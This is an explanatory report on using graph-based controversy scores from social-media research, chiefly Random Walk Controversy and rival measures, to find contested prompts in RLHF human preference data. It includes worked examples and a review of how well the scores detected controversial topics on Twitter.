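# Graph-based controversy scores as a way to find contested prompts in human preference data

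## What is a contested prompt, and why look for one?

A contested prompt is a request to an AI system for which the people judging the responses have opposing preferences, and would still have them if asked again. Such prompts appear in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for shaping the behaviour of language models. Raters read a prompt with two or more candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. A prompt and its responses form a comparison. Developers use many comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response to predict human preference, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

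Raters often disagree. When several of them judge the same comparison, the shares who chose each response make up its vote split. A 50-50 split is ambiguous because the raters may belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may have had no view and clicked at random. A developer who knew the cause could respond accordingly. Clearer instructions and more votes may fix random clicking, but more votes won't produce an answer that two opposed groups both prefer.

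Researchers who study social media have built scores that use the pattern of who endorses whom to measure whether a heated topic really divides users into two sides. Those scores might also work on raters. The reason to try them there is that raters' votes are used to train the reward model.

### From votes to rewards

In the most common interface, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the rater marks a point on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. A five-point scale has a midpoint for ties, but an eight-point scale does not, so a rater who sees no difference must still lean one way. Developers have often discarded how strong the preference was and trained the reward model only on which option the rater chose.

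The MultiPref dataset has about 10,000 comparisons, with four raters each. Raters chose one of the two responses or a tie, and if they chose a response, they said whether it was significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, with three to five raters each. Its raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the preference. Both datasets first came out with only aggregated labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual votes in *Diverging Preferences*.

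Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets have only a single rater per comparison or a single aggregated label. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an outside analyst typically sees the prompt, the responses, the label and often a timestamp. The rater's identity influenced the choice, but the reward model never receives it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this kind of information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

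The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and a response. Developers connect rewards to votes through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal and climbs towards 1 as r_A rises above r_B. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged.

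Training adjusts the rewards so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B and σ(d) for the probability in the formula above. The average loss per vote, which training tries to make small, is then

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. It reaches zero where σ(d) = p, that is, where the predicted probability equals the actual share of raters. Solving for d gives the best-fitting gap:

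d = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 0 at 50%, about 0.4 at 60%, about 1.1 at 75%, and about 2.2 at 90%. No finite gap is the best fit for a unanimous vote, because a larger gap always fits a little better. One standard fix is to add a small penalty on large rewards.

This calculation assumes that the model fits each comparison separately and that training uses every vote. Often neither is true. If the developers keep only the majority's choice, a 3-2 vote is recorded the same way as a 5-0 vote, and p becomes 1. When a prompt has three responses, the model's three rewards must fit three vote splits at once. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the two reward gaps add up to 4.4, so a model that fits both splits must predict that nearly 99% prefer A to C, even if the true share is 80%. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar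 (2026) work out which patterns of preference a Bradley-Terry model can represent.

The last step, training the language model on the rewards, can magnify a majority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the standard formula, in which ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(d/β). Here d is the reward gap between the two responses, and β controls how tightly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. An 80-20 vote for A gives a gap of about 1.39, which multiplies the odds of A by four at β = 1 and by four to the tenth power, or about a million, at β = 0.1. At the lower β, the model almost never produces the response that a fifth of the raters preferred.

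### Two camps or a hundred coins

When 100 raters compare responses A and B, 50 might firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B, or all 100 might choose by tossing a coin. Both cases give p = 0.5 and a best-fitting gap of 0. The loss formula contains no information about the raters except p, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases, regardless of its size or how long it trains.

Lopsided votes have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. If 80% of users are well off and everyone votes by their own situation,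 the reward gap is 1.39, the same as if every user mildly preferred the other content and chose it with 80% probability. A search for contested prompts that looked only for votes near 50-50 would miss this case.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that an anonymous vote reveals little about why raters split. They describe each comparison by three quantities. The first is the average direction of preference, which the vote split gives directly. The second, τ, is persistent disagreement, meaning how much raters' average answers differ from one another, setting aside each rater's own wavering. The third, α, is the share of judgments in which the rater has no strict preference but the interface forces a choice. When the vote is 50-50, any nonnegative τ and α that add up to at most 1 fit the data equally well. Each rater's preference could be a coin toss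 (τ and α are both 0), raters could be split into two firm camps (τ is 1), or they could all be indifferent (α is 1). No statistical test on the votes alone can separate such cases, because a test that correctly identifies one case more than half the time will also mistake another for it more than half the time.

They solve this by asking the same rater twice. They compare how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. If raters form two firm camps of equal size, two random raters disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves. If raters choose by coin toss, both rates are 50%. If the camps are equal but each rater sticks to their own side only 80% of the time, different raters still disagree 50% of the time, the same rater gives conflicting answers 32% of the time,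 and τ is 0.36.

This result means that "would persist if asked again", in the definition of a contested prompt, could be measured. It assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's leanings. A rater who remembers clicking A and clicks it again to be consistent will seem to have a firm preference without having one. Collecting enough votes is also difficult. Saravanan and colleagues checked their theory in simulations with 512 anonymous votes per comparison and up to 64 additional repeated pairs, whereas MultiPref has four votes.

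Knowing who made each judgment can also help when no rater answers the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues proved that a broad class of standard estimators cannot reliably recover the spread of preferences among different types of people from anonymous comparisons. Recovering it becomes possible once the data link pairs of judgments by the same person, even if the two judgments are about different prompts. A rater who has judged 200 prompts once each therefore provides many usable pairs.

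### Why votes split

When most people think of a contested prompt, they have in mind one where raters hold opposed values. An example is the prompt "Should doctors help dying patients end their lives if they ask?", with one response arguing for and one against. Many raters already have an answer before they read the responses, and won't change it.

Raters also differ in taste. Given "Write a toast for my sister's wedding", some will prefer a short, tender version and others a long one with jokes. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from style, such as length and formatting. These preferences can be stable, so a prompt of this kind can count as contested, although a developer may not worry much about it because less is at stake.

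When a task is ambiguous, raters may want the same thing but read the prompt differently. For example, one response to "What's the best way to get to Georgia?" could describe flights to Tbilisi and another the drive to Atlanta. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real, more serious example, the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. The date that seems natural to a rater may well depend on where they grew up.

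Carelessness can also cause disagreement. "What is 15% of 240?" has one right answer, 36, but a tired rater may pick a wrong response if it is longer and more confidently worded. Xu and colleagues classify sloppiness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces as errors, which better training and design can reduce, and distinguish them from legitimate differences between people.

The boundaries are less clear than the four examples suggest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many respondents, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. Raters may likewise read every word and still have no stable preference to report, in which case their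 votes would vary at random if they were asked again.

If raters still disagree when asked again, the prompt is worth examining, but the repeated answers don't show why they disagree. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot catch this. The prompt is contested by the definition used here, since the opposed preferences persist, but clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

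Votes depend on the responses as well as the prompt. If the question about dying patients is paired with two responses that take the same side, one of them full of spelling mistakes, nearly everyone will choose the other. "Contested prompt" is therefore shorthand for a prompt whose candidate responses reveal raters' disagreement. Forcing raters to choose can also overstate that disagreement. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two of the three people who judged them. That is a low threshold, but the result suggests that some raters on opposite sides of a vote would have accepted either response.

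### The vocabulary of graphs, and the proposal

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. In a graph of social media users, each vertex is a person, and an edge might mean that one person shared the other's post. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. A random walk starts at some vertex and repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen edge from its current vertex.

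Random walks are useful because they tend to stay within one part of a graph when few edges connect it to the rest. Suppose six raters form two groups of three. Each rater has an edge to the other two in their group, and a single edge joins the groups. The two vertices at the ends of that edge have degree 3, and the other four have degree 2. A walk can cross only from one of those two vertices, and it does so one time in three. Over a long walk, one step in seven crosses. If all six raters are instead connected to each other, every vertex has degree 5 and three steps in five cross between the groups.

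Garimella and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media*, based a measure of controversy on this behaviour. They take a graph of the users who discuss a topic, divide it into two sides, and calculate how rarely random walks cross between them. The difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics can be visible when the graphs are drawn. In *Exploring Controversy in Twitter* (2015), the graph of who retweeted whom under the hashtag #russia_march forms two clumps, while the graph for #sxsw, a festival in Texas, forms one.

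The proposal examined here applies the same idea to preference data. It builds a graph of raters with edges between those who tend to agree, divides the graph into two sides, and computes a controversy score that measures how separate the sides are. If they are well separated, it flags as contested the prompts on which the two sides vote for different responses.

The graph is useful because it draws on how each rater voted across many prompts, information that a single vote split leaves out. If the same people keep ending up on the same side, random voting becomes a poor explanation for the split. The proposal depends on the existence of camps, which are groups whose members side with each other and against another group on many prompts. A prompt that firmly divides raters, but along a line that no other prompt shares, would have little effect on the graph.

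No published study appears to have computed a controversy score on the comparisons used to train reward models. The nearest work uses other data or other measures. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often each pair agrees on subjective labelling tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but does not score how separate the groups are. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) introduces a measure of how much a given group of raters contributes to polarized judgments of online comments, starting from groups the analyst already knows. The evidence for controversy scores comes from social networks, where people choose whom to follow and what to share, whereas raters mostly judge what they are assigned and seldom know about the other raters.

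## How does a graph-based controversy score work?

The procedure in *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* builds a conversation graph, cuts it in two, and scores how separate the two parts are. A longer version with almost the same title, *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2017), widened the definition of a topic and made the score much faster to compute.

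A researcher can change one stage and keep the others. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) compared eight scores that all start from a graph divided into two sides and differ only in how they measure the separation.

### Building the conversation graph

A conversation graph covers one topic. The simplest way to define a topic on Twitter is by a hashtag, but opposing sides often use different ones. When Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke to the US Congress in March 2015, some users wrote #istandwithisrael and others #shutupbibi. Garimella and colleagues therefore start from one hashtag, such as #netanyahuspeech, and add the 20 most similar ones. Hashtags are similar if the same words and other hashtags tend to appear beside them. The measure discounts hashtags like #follow that appear beside almost anything.

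Each user who posts on the topic becomes a vertex. An edge connects two users if there have been at least two retweets between them, in either direction, under the same hashtag. A retweet forwards someone else's post, which usually signals agreement. Retweets with an added comment don't count.

The researchers chose a threshold of two retweets per edge after preliminary trials in which a threshold of one gave unreliable results. They presume that one retweet is too weak a sign of endorsement. A user might, for instance, retweet a single news item from someone they otherwise disagree with. A higher threshold would remove more of these accidental edges, but also many real ties. However, the same group's public demonstration, *Exploring Controversy in Twitter*, drew an edge after one retweet, and so did Salloum and colleagues.

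The resulting graphs are sparse. The hashtag #beefban, about an Indian government ban on beef, yielded 84,543 tweets but a graph of only 1,610 users and 1,978 edges. Adding related hashtags expanded the graph to 21,590 users and 30,180 edges. In both versions, the average user is connected to fewer than three others. The edges are also unweighted, so fifty retweets between two users count the same as two.

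The type of contact used to build the graph makes a large difference. Graphs of who follows whom also worked. Graphs based on shared links or hashtags did not, because the two sides overlapped even on highly disputed topics. Earlier research had found that people retweet those they agree with and mention those they don't, so Garimella and colleagues tried treating mentions as negative edges, but this divided users less well than retweets alone. The final graph therefore records only agreement, and two users without an edge may be opponents or may never have encountered each other.

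The follow graph includes only users who discussed the topic, because friendships formed for other reasons would make the sides harder to tell apart. Salloum and colleagues note that measuring unrelated topics together lowers the scores, no matter how divided people are on each one. This could be a problem for preference data, because a rater graph would have to combine many prompts.

### Cutting the graph in two

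The second stage uses METIS, a general program for splitting graphs. Engineers mostly use it to divide a large computation among processors, so that each has the same amount of work and they exchange as little data as possible. According to its manual, *METIS* (Karypis, 2011), the program searches for parts of nearly equal size with as few edges as possible between them. If the parts didn't have to be nearly equal, the best cut would often be trivial. For example, it might separate a single user who has only one edge, because that cuts only one edge.

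A graph with thousands of vertices can be halved in too many ways to check them all, so METIS first shrinks the graph. It repeatedly merges neighbouring vertices in pairs until only a few hundred remain. It divides this small graph and then undoes the merging step by step. At each step, it moves vertices near the border to the other part if that improves the division. This is fast and usually works well, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible cut.

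METIS always divides a graph into the number of parts the user requests, which must be at least two. It splits the retweets about a music festival into two sides just as it does those about a war. Garimella and colleagues describe the second stage as identifying the two sides on the assumption that users are split. Finding two sides is therefore no evidence of controversy, and the score has to show whether the split is real.

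Splitting the graph into equal parts can also distort the result. By default, METIS lets a part exceed its target size by 0.1% or 3%, depending on the algorithm. Suppose that 900 users support a policy and 100 oppose it, with no edges between the two groups. With the 3% limit, neither part can have more than 515 users, so the part with the opponents must include at least 385 supporters. The cut then divides the supporters, who may have many edges between them. The analyst can ask for parts of 900 and 100 instead, but must know those sizes in advance.

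Some disputes have more than two sides. In a graph of retweets about gun control, earlier researchers had separated gun rights advocates, gun control supporters and moderates by hand. METIS grouped the moderates with the gun control supporters, which was sensible, but its output doesn't show that a third group exists. Garimella and colleagues also tried three other types of algorithm for this stage. They found no significant difference and chose METIS because its divisions looked cleanest when drawn.

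### Random Walk Controversy

The third stage computes a controversy score from the divided graph. Garimella and colleagues favour Random Walk Controversy (RWC), which measures how likely a random user on one side is to come across prominent users on the other.

Let the two sides be X and Y, and let the hubs be the k vertices with the highest degree on each side. On Twitter, a high degree suggests that many people have endorsed the user's posts on the topic. Among raters it would mean something else, perhaps only that the person has judged many comparisons, so this reasoning does not automatically carry over.

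Next, choose one side by a fair coin toss and choose a random vertex on that side. Start a random walk there and let it run until it reaches a hub on either side. Record where the walk started and where it ended, and repeat many times. Write P_AB for the probability that a walk started in A, given that it ended in B. Then

RWC = P_XX P_YY − P_YX P_XY

For one walk that ended in X and one that ended in Y, the first product in the formula is the probability that both started on the side where they ended, and the second is the probability that both started on the opposite side.

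The formula can be simplified. Every walk that ended in X started in either X or Y, so P_XX + P_YX = 1. In the same way, P_YY + P_XY = 1. Substituting for the two crossing probabilities gives

RWC = P_XX P_YY − (1 − P_XX)(1 − P_YY) = P_XX + P_YY − 1

For example, if P_XX is 0.9 and P_YY is 0.7, RWC is 0.6. The score is 1 when every walk ends on the side where it started, 0 when the side where a walk ends gives no information about the side where it started, and negative when walks tend to end on the opposite side.

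Garimella and colleagues use the probability that a walk started on a given side, given where it ended. They do this so that the score doesn't depend on how many walks each side attracts, which could vary with the total degree of its vertices. Salloum and colleagues instead use the probability that a walk ends on a given side, given where it started, and the results can differ. Suppose that 90% of walks from X end in X, but only half of the walks from Y end in Y. Their definition gives 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.40. Under the original definition, if 100 walks start from each side, 140 end in X, of which 90 started there, and 60 end in Y, of which 50 started there. The score is then 90/140 + 50/60 − 1, or about 0.48. When the two sides are symmetric, both definitions give the same score.

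### A worked example

Eight people form a graph. Hub h has edges to a, b and c, and hub g has edges to d, e and f. One more edge joins c and d. The best cut into equal halves puts h, a, b and c in X and g, d, e and f in Y, so only the edge between c and d crosses. Let k be 1, so that each side has one hub.

A walk that starts at h ends immediately, in X. From a or b the only possible move is to h, so those walks end in X too. The only uncertain start in X is c. Let x be the probability that a walk now at c ends at h. Half the time it moves directly to h. Otherwise it moves to d, and from there it goes on to g half the time and back to c half the time. So

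x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x

which gives x = 2/3. Averaged over the four possible starting points, a walk from X ends in X with probability (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) / 4 = 11/12. The two sides are mirror images and walks start on each equally often, so P_XX and P_YY are also 11/12. RWC is 11/12 + 11/12 − 1 = 5/6.

With two more edges across the divide, a–e and b–f, each of a, b and c has one edge to h and one to a person on the other side. A walk from any of them therefore ends at h with probability 2/3. The average over the four starting points is (1 + 3 × 2/3) / 4 = 3/4, and RWC falls to 1/2.

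A quarter of the walks in this example start at a hub, so they count as staying on their own side without taking a step. Without these walks, the probability of staying is 8/9 in the first graph and 2/3 in the second. RWC falls from 5/6 to 7/9 in the first and from 1/2 to 1/3 in the second. The increase from hub starts is unrelated to camps, and it also inflates the scores of random networks.

The score also depends on the number of hubs. With two hubs per side in the first graph, c and d become hubs because they have the next highest degree. Walks then stop at c or d before they can cross the only bridge, so RWC rises to 1 even though the graph is the same.

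The second graph also shows how much the score depends on the cut. Seven ways of halving that graph cut only three edges each, so the sides used above are not the only good choice. METIS's criterion doesn't favor any of the seven. One of them puts h, a, b and e on one side and g, c, d and f on the other, which gives an RWC of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Large graphs have far more near-ties, and the score depends on which one the program returns.

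### Faster and adaptive versions

Garimella and colleagues first computed RWC by simulating 10,000 walks per graph, which was slow. In the restart version, a walk that reaches a hub jumps back to a random vertex on the side where it began. A computer can calculate the long-run share of time such a walk spends at each vertex without simulating any steps, once for walks from X and once for walks from Y. The score is then calculated with the same formula as before, using the time the two walks spend at each side's hubs. The restart version was up to 200 times faster, and its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the simulated ones.

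The two versions differ slightly. The restart formulas weight each side by its number of users, whereas the original starts half of its walks on each side. This makes little difference when METIS has already made the sides nearly equal. Garimella and colleagues also used a ready-made routine for PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. By default, the routine has a 15% chance at every step of sending the walk back to its starting side, even if it hasn't reached a hub. These extra restarts interrupt long walks, which are the most likely to have crossed, and raise the first score in the worked example from 0.83 to about 0.87.

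The same computation can start and restart at a single user to measure how closely that user is tied to each side's hubs. In the first graph above, a is tied only to h, while c is also partly tied to g.

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*, used another variant to find which new contacts would bring two camps together fastest. Their score is the time that walks spend at their own side's hubs minus the time they spend at the other side's. For two large stars, each with one leader whom everyone else on that side endorses, they proved that the single new endorsement that lowers the score most is from one leader to the other. With the usual 15% restart chance, that endorsement lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.51. If an ordinary follower endorses the opposing leader instead, the score barely changes when the stars are very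 large.

In the original RWC, an edge between the two leaders would have no effect, because walks stop when they reach a hub and so never travel along an edge between two hubs. The two measures called RWC therefore treat the most important kind of bridge in opposite ways, and anyone who reports a score needs to say which one they used.

Salloum and colleagues made the number of hubs depend on the size of the graph. With a fixed k (they used 10), hubs make up a much larger share of a small graph than of a big one, so scores from graphs of different sizes are hard to compare. Their adaptive version takes the top 1% of each side instead. They chose 1% after some initial tests, and the scores still depend on the percentage.

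Software can add further settings. In netseg, a programming library for measuring segregation in networks, the user must set a maximum length for the walks, according to the documentation page *Random Walk Controversy*. In one example there, with 200 vertices and at most 20 steps, 2,336 of 10,000 walks never reached a hub. In another, on retweets from the 2010 US midterm elections, 8,154 walks failed because they could follow retweets in only one direction and got stuck. The library computes the score only from the walks that finish, which are likely to be the short ones and so have had less chance to cross to the other side. It gives the retweets a score of 0.24, while Garimella and colleagues reported 0.77 for Twitter data on the same elections. A score such as 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the settings used.

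### Rival scores

RWC depends on access to hubs. Other scores apply different tests to the same divided graph, and the simplest is to count edges.

The **E-I index** compares the number of internal edges, I, which join people on the same side, with the number of external edges, E, which cross between the sides:

E-I = (I − E) / (I + E)

The index is 1 if no edges cross between the groups and 0 if half of them do. (Salloum and colleagues print it as a ratio of external to internal edges, but the range they give, from −1 to 1, fits the version here.) Every crossing edge counts equally, whether it links two leaders or two people whom nobody else retweets. The index therefore registers contact between hubs, which RWC cannot, but it doesn't measure whether that contact reaches anyone else.

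Unequal sides mislead it. If 1,000 people make contact at random and the sides have 900 and 100 members, about 82% of edges will be internal by chance alone, and the index will be 0.64. An adaptive version avoids this by replacing counts with densities. Let s_X be the share of all possible edges within X that actually exist, s_Y the same for Y, and s_XY the share of possible edges between the sides that exist. Then

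adaptive E-I = (s_X + s_Y − 2s_XY) / (s_X + s_Y + 2s_XY)

With random contact the three densities are about equal and the score is close to 0.

**Modularity** also corrects for chance, but it takes account of how active people are. It subtracts the share of internal edges that would be expected if everyone kept their degree and the edges were otherwise placed at random. With m edges in total, and with D_X and D_Y as the summed degrees of the two sides,

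Q = I/m − (D_X/2m)² − (D_Y/2m)²

If one side consists of very active users, many edges among them are expected by chance, so those edges raise modularity less. The adaptive E-I index doesn't correct for activity because it accounts only for the number of people. For two sides with equal total degree, modularity (Q) is exactly half the E-I index and cannot exceed 0.5.

Two groups with few edges between them are not necessarily opposed. For example, people who retweet astronomers and people who retweet gardeners may form two clusters without disagreeing about anything. In *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries*, Guerra, Meira and colleagues objected to modularity for this reason and proposed looking at the people on the border between groups. Their **boundary connectivity** score measures whether those people avoid contact with others on the border.

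A boundary vertex has at least one neighbour on the other side, and at least one neighbour on its own side who has no contact across. All other vertices are internal. For each boundary vertex u, let d_i(u) be its number of edges to internal vertices and d_b(u) its number of edges to boundary vertices on either side. The score is

B = average over boundary vertices of d_i(u) / (d_b(u) + d_i(u)), minus 0.5

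Someone with nine edges to internal vertices and one to a boundary vertex contributes 0.4, while someone with equal numbers of each contributes 0. Unlike the E-I index and modularity, the score can distinguish sides that are reluctant to connect from sides that are friendly, even when the total number of crossing edges is the same. It does not measure the structure deeper inside each side, and a handful of boundary vertices can determine the result for thousands of people.

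The **dipole moment** is named after a quantity in physics that describes how far apart positive and negative charges are. It comes from *Measuring Political Polarization* (2015), a study of Twitter users in Venezuela around the death of President Hugo Chávez. The study started from politicians, journalists and media accounts whose political positions were public. Garimella and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require known positions, so they start from the 5% of vertices with the highest degree on each side. They assign +1 to these vertices on one side and −1 to those on the other. Every other vertex then repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' values until the values settle.

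Let n⁺ and n⁻ be the numbers of people who end up with positive and negative values, and n the total number of people. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average values in the two groups. Then

dipole moment = (1 − |n⁺ − n⁻| / n) × |m⁺ − m⁻| / 2

The averaging is closely related to RWC. A person's final value equals the probability that a random walk from them reaches a +1 hub first, minus the probability that it reaches a −1 hub first. The dipole moment differs from RWC mainly in its first factor, which lowers the score when one group is larger. Two completely separate groups of 900 and 100 people would have a dipole moment of 0.2, but an RWC of 1 if the second stage had found the right groups. The dipole moment can therefore distinguish an evenly split population from one with a small, isolated group.

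In this version, a person's value depends only on their position in the graph, so a mild supporter and a fanatic who both retweet one side's leader get the same value. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia argue, in work announced by the research group NERDS, that every existing measure misses at least one of three things: how extreme opinions are, how much people gather in echo chambers, and how those chambers are arranged in the network. They propose a measure that accounts for all three, which requires a number for each person's opinion as well as a graph.

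**Edge betweenness** measures how much of a bottleneck each edge is. For every pair of people, an edge gets credit for the share of the shortest paths between them that use it, and these credits are added up. If only a few bridges connect the sides, every shortest path from one side to the other must use one of them, so their totals are high. In the eight-person graph with one bridge, c–d is on the shortest paths for 16 of the 28 pairs, while the other six edges average 9.7. With three bridges, each bridge totals 5.3 and each of the other edges 6.3, so the bridges no longer stand out.

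The score compares the whole distribution of these totals for crossing edges with the distribution for all other edges. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is 0 when they are the same:

betweenness score = 1 − exp(−D)

This can show that two sides depend on a few fragile links, even when those links connect ordinary users rather than hubs. But D measures only how different the distributions are, not which is higher, so crossing edges that carry unusually little traffic would also raise the score. The method also needs enough crossing edges to estimate a distribution, and the one-bridge graph has only one.

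**Embedding distance** starts from a drawing. A layout program places the vertices on a page so that edges pull their ends together while all vertices push each other apart. Let d_X and d_Y be the average distances between people on the same side, and d_XY the average distance between people on different sides. Then

embedding score = 1 − (d_X + d_Y) / (2 d_XY)

If people are on average 2 cm from others on their own side and 8 cm from those on the other side, the embedding score is 0.75. Because the score uses the distances between all pairs, it should still detect two distant camps with a large group of moderates between them. METIS would have to split the moderates, and many edges would cross that split, so the edge-counting scores would be low. Such layouts tend to separate the same clusters that raise modularity, so the embedding score probably shares some of modularity's faults.

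Six of these scores are easy to compute by hand for the eight-person graph. Every graph in the table has the same two sides, with one hub per side. The last column is for the one-bridge graph with an edge added between the two hubs.

| Score | Only c–d crosses | a–e and b–f added | Only h–g added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Dipole moment | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| E-I index | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
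| Adaptive E-I index | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Modularity | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Boundary connectivity | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Linking the two leaders doesn't change RWC or the dipole moment, because the hubs' values are fixed and walks stop at them. The three scores that count edges fall, as most people would expect. Boundary connectivity rises, so by this score the friendly link makes the group more divided. Once h has an edge to g, c no longer has a neighbour on its own side that lacks outside contact, so c stops being a boundary vertex. The same happens to d. The hubs become the boundary, and each has three edges to internal vertices and only one to the other hub.

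## How well do the scores pick out controversial topics?

### Twenty hashtags from 2015

The main test of these scores used 20 Twitter topics, each built around a hashtag that trended in the first half of 2015. Garimella and colleagues labeled ten of them controversial, including India's beef ban, the Baltimore riots, and an Indiana pizzeria's refusal to cater a gay wedding. The other ten included Mother's Day, the film *Jurassic World*, and the earthquake in Nepal. The controversial topics had all received wide media coverage, and the researchers found no clear sign of a dispute in a sample of tweets on the others.

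For each topic, they built a retweet graph and a follow graph, split each in two with METIS, and computed five scores. They used only eight topics, four of each kind, during development to avoid tuning the scores to these examples, but the published results pool all 20 topics, including those eight.

RWC separated controversial topics from non-controversial ones most clearly, on both types of graph. Edge betweenness and embedding distance separated them less well, with some overlap. Boundary connectivity and the dipole moment failed to separate them, and on the retweet graphs their scores for the two kinds of topic were almost indistinguishable.

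This test was easy in some ways, because it compared heated public disputes with concerts, holidays and disasters and included no topics in between. Garimella and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective and that 20 topics is a small sample, and they left disputes with more than two sides for later work.

The two sets of topics also differ in ways unrelated to taking sides. According to the published sizes of the retweet graphs, the average user has about 3.6 connections in a typical controversial topic and 2.5 in a typical uncontroversial one. Ranking the topics by this number alone puts a randomly chosen controversial topic above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1). RWC probably doesn't just measure the number of connections, since extra connections usually make a graph harder to divide cleanly.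 But because the number of connections separates the two sets this well, a score's ability to separate them is weak evidence that it detects opposing sides.

A later attempt to reproduce the result failed. *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks* (2020) reran the released RWC code on the same 20 retweet graphs, but with only half the users in the very large #mothersday graph. The controversial topics scored between 0.46 and 0.82, and the others between 0.32 and 0.97. Five of the ten highest scores belonged to uncontroversial topics. The listed scores give an AUC of 0.51, no better than chance. The paper was promoting a rival method, which did no better on these graphs. The paper doesn't explain why its scores differ so much from the original ones, and the original result is hard to rely on until someone does.

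Garimella and colleagues also scored individual users by how close they were to each side's hubs, and compared the scores with human ratings of 500 users from an earlier study. Agreement was "fair" by the usual convention, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters for preference data because the proposal needs to put raters on the right side as well as get the overall score right.

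### Networks from earlier studies

Garimella and colleagues then tested the scores on seven networks that other researchers had already classified. One covers links between US political blogs around the 2004 election, and another covers tweets about the 2010 midterms. The other five come from the study by Guerra and colleagues that introduced boundary connectivity. They include retweets about gun control after the Sandy Hook school shooting, a karate club that split in two after a conflict, and Facebook friendships at a Brazilian university.

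| Network | People or blogs | Controversial? | RWC | Edge betweenness | Embedding distance | Boundary connectivity | Dipole moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1,222 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Twitter politics | 18,470 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Gun control | 33,254 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Two Brazilian football teams | 20,594 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
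| Karate club | 34 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Facebook university | 281 | No | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Two New York sports teams | 95,924 | No | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

RWC is high for three of the controversial networks, but the political blogs, a standard example of a divided network, score only 0.07 more than the university friendships. Garimella and colleagues suggest that linking to a blog takes more thought than retweeting, and that the scores suit social media better.

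RWC clearly misses the karate club, giving it the lowest score of the seven even though the club did break apart. The researchers suspect that 34 people are too few for a measure based on random walks. RWC can also be too high for small networks. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the original work, note in *DSP* that walks starting at a hub can inflate the score substantially when hubs make up a large share of the network. A graph of the raters who judged a single prompt would usually be far smaller than the karate club, since MultiPref has only four raters per comparison, and the only way to get a larger graph is to pool many prompts.

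The table also complicates the claim that RWC is the best score. Boundary connectivity, which failed on the hashtags, ranks all seven of these networks correctly, as do edge betweenness and embedding distance. RWC and the dipole moment misrank the karate club. Boundary connectivity had an advantage here because five of the networks come from the study that introduced it, and RWC had a similar advantage on the hashtags.

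### Venezuela and the trending hashtags

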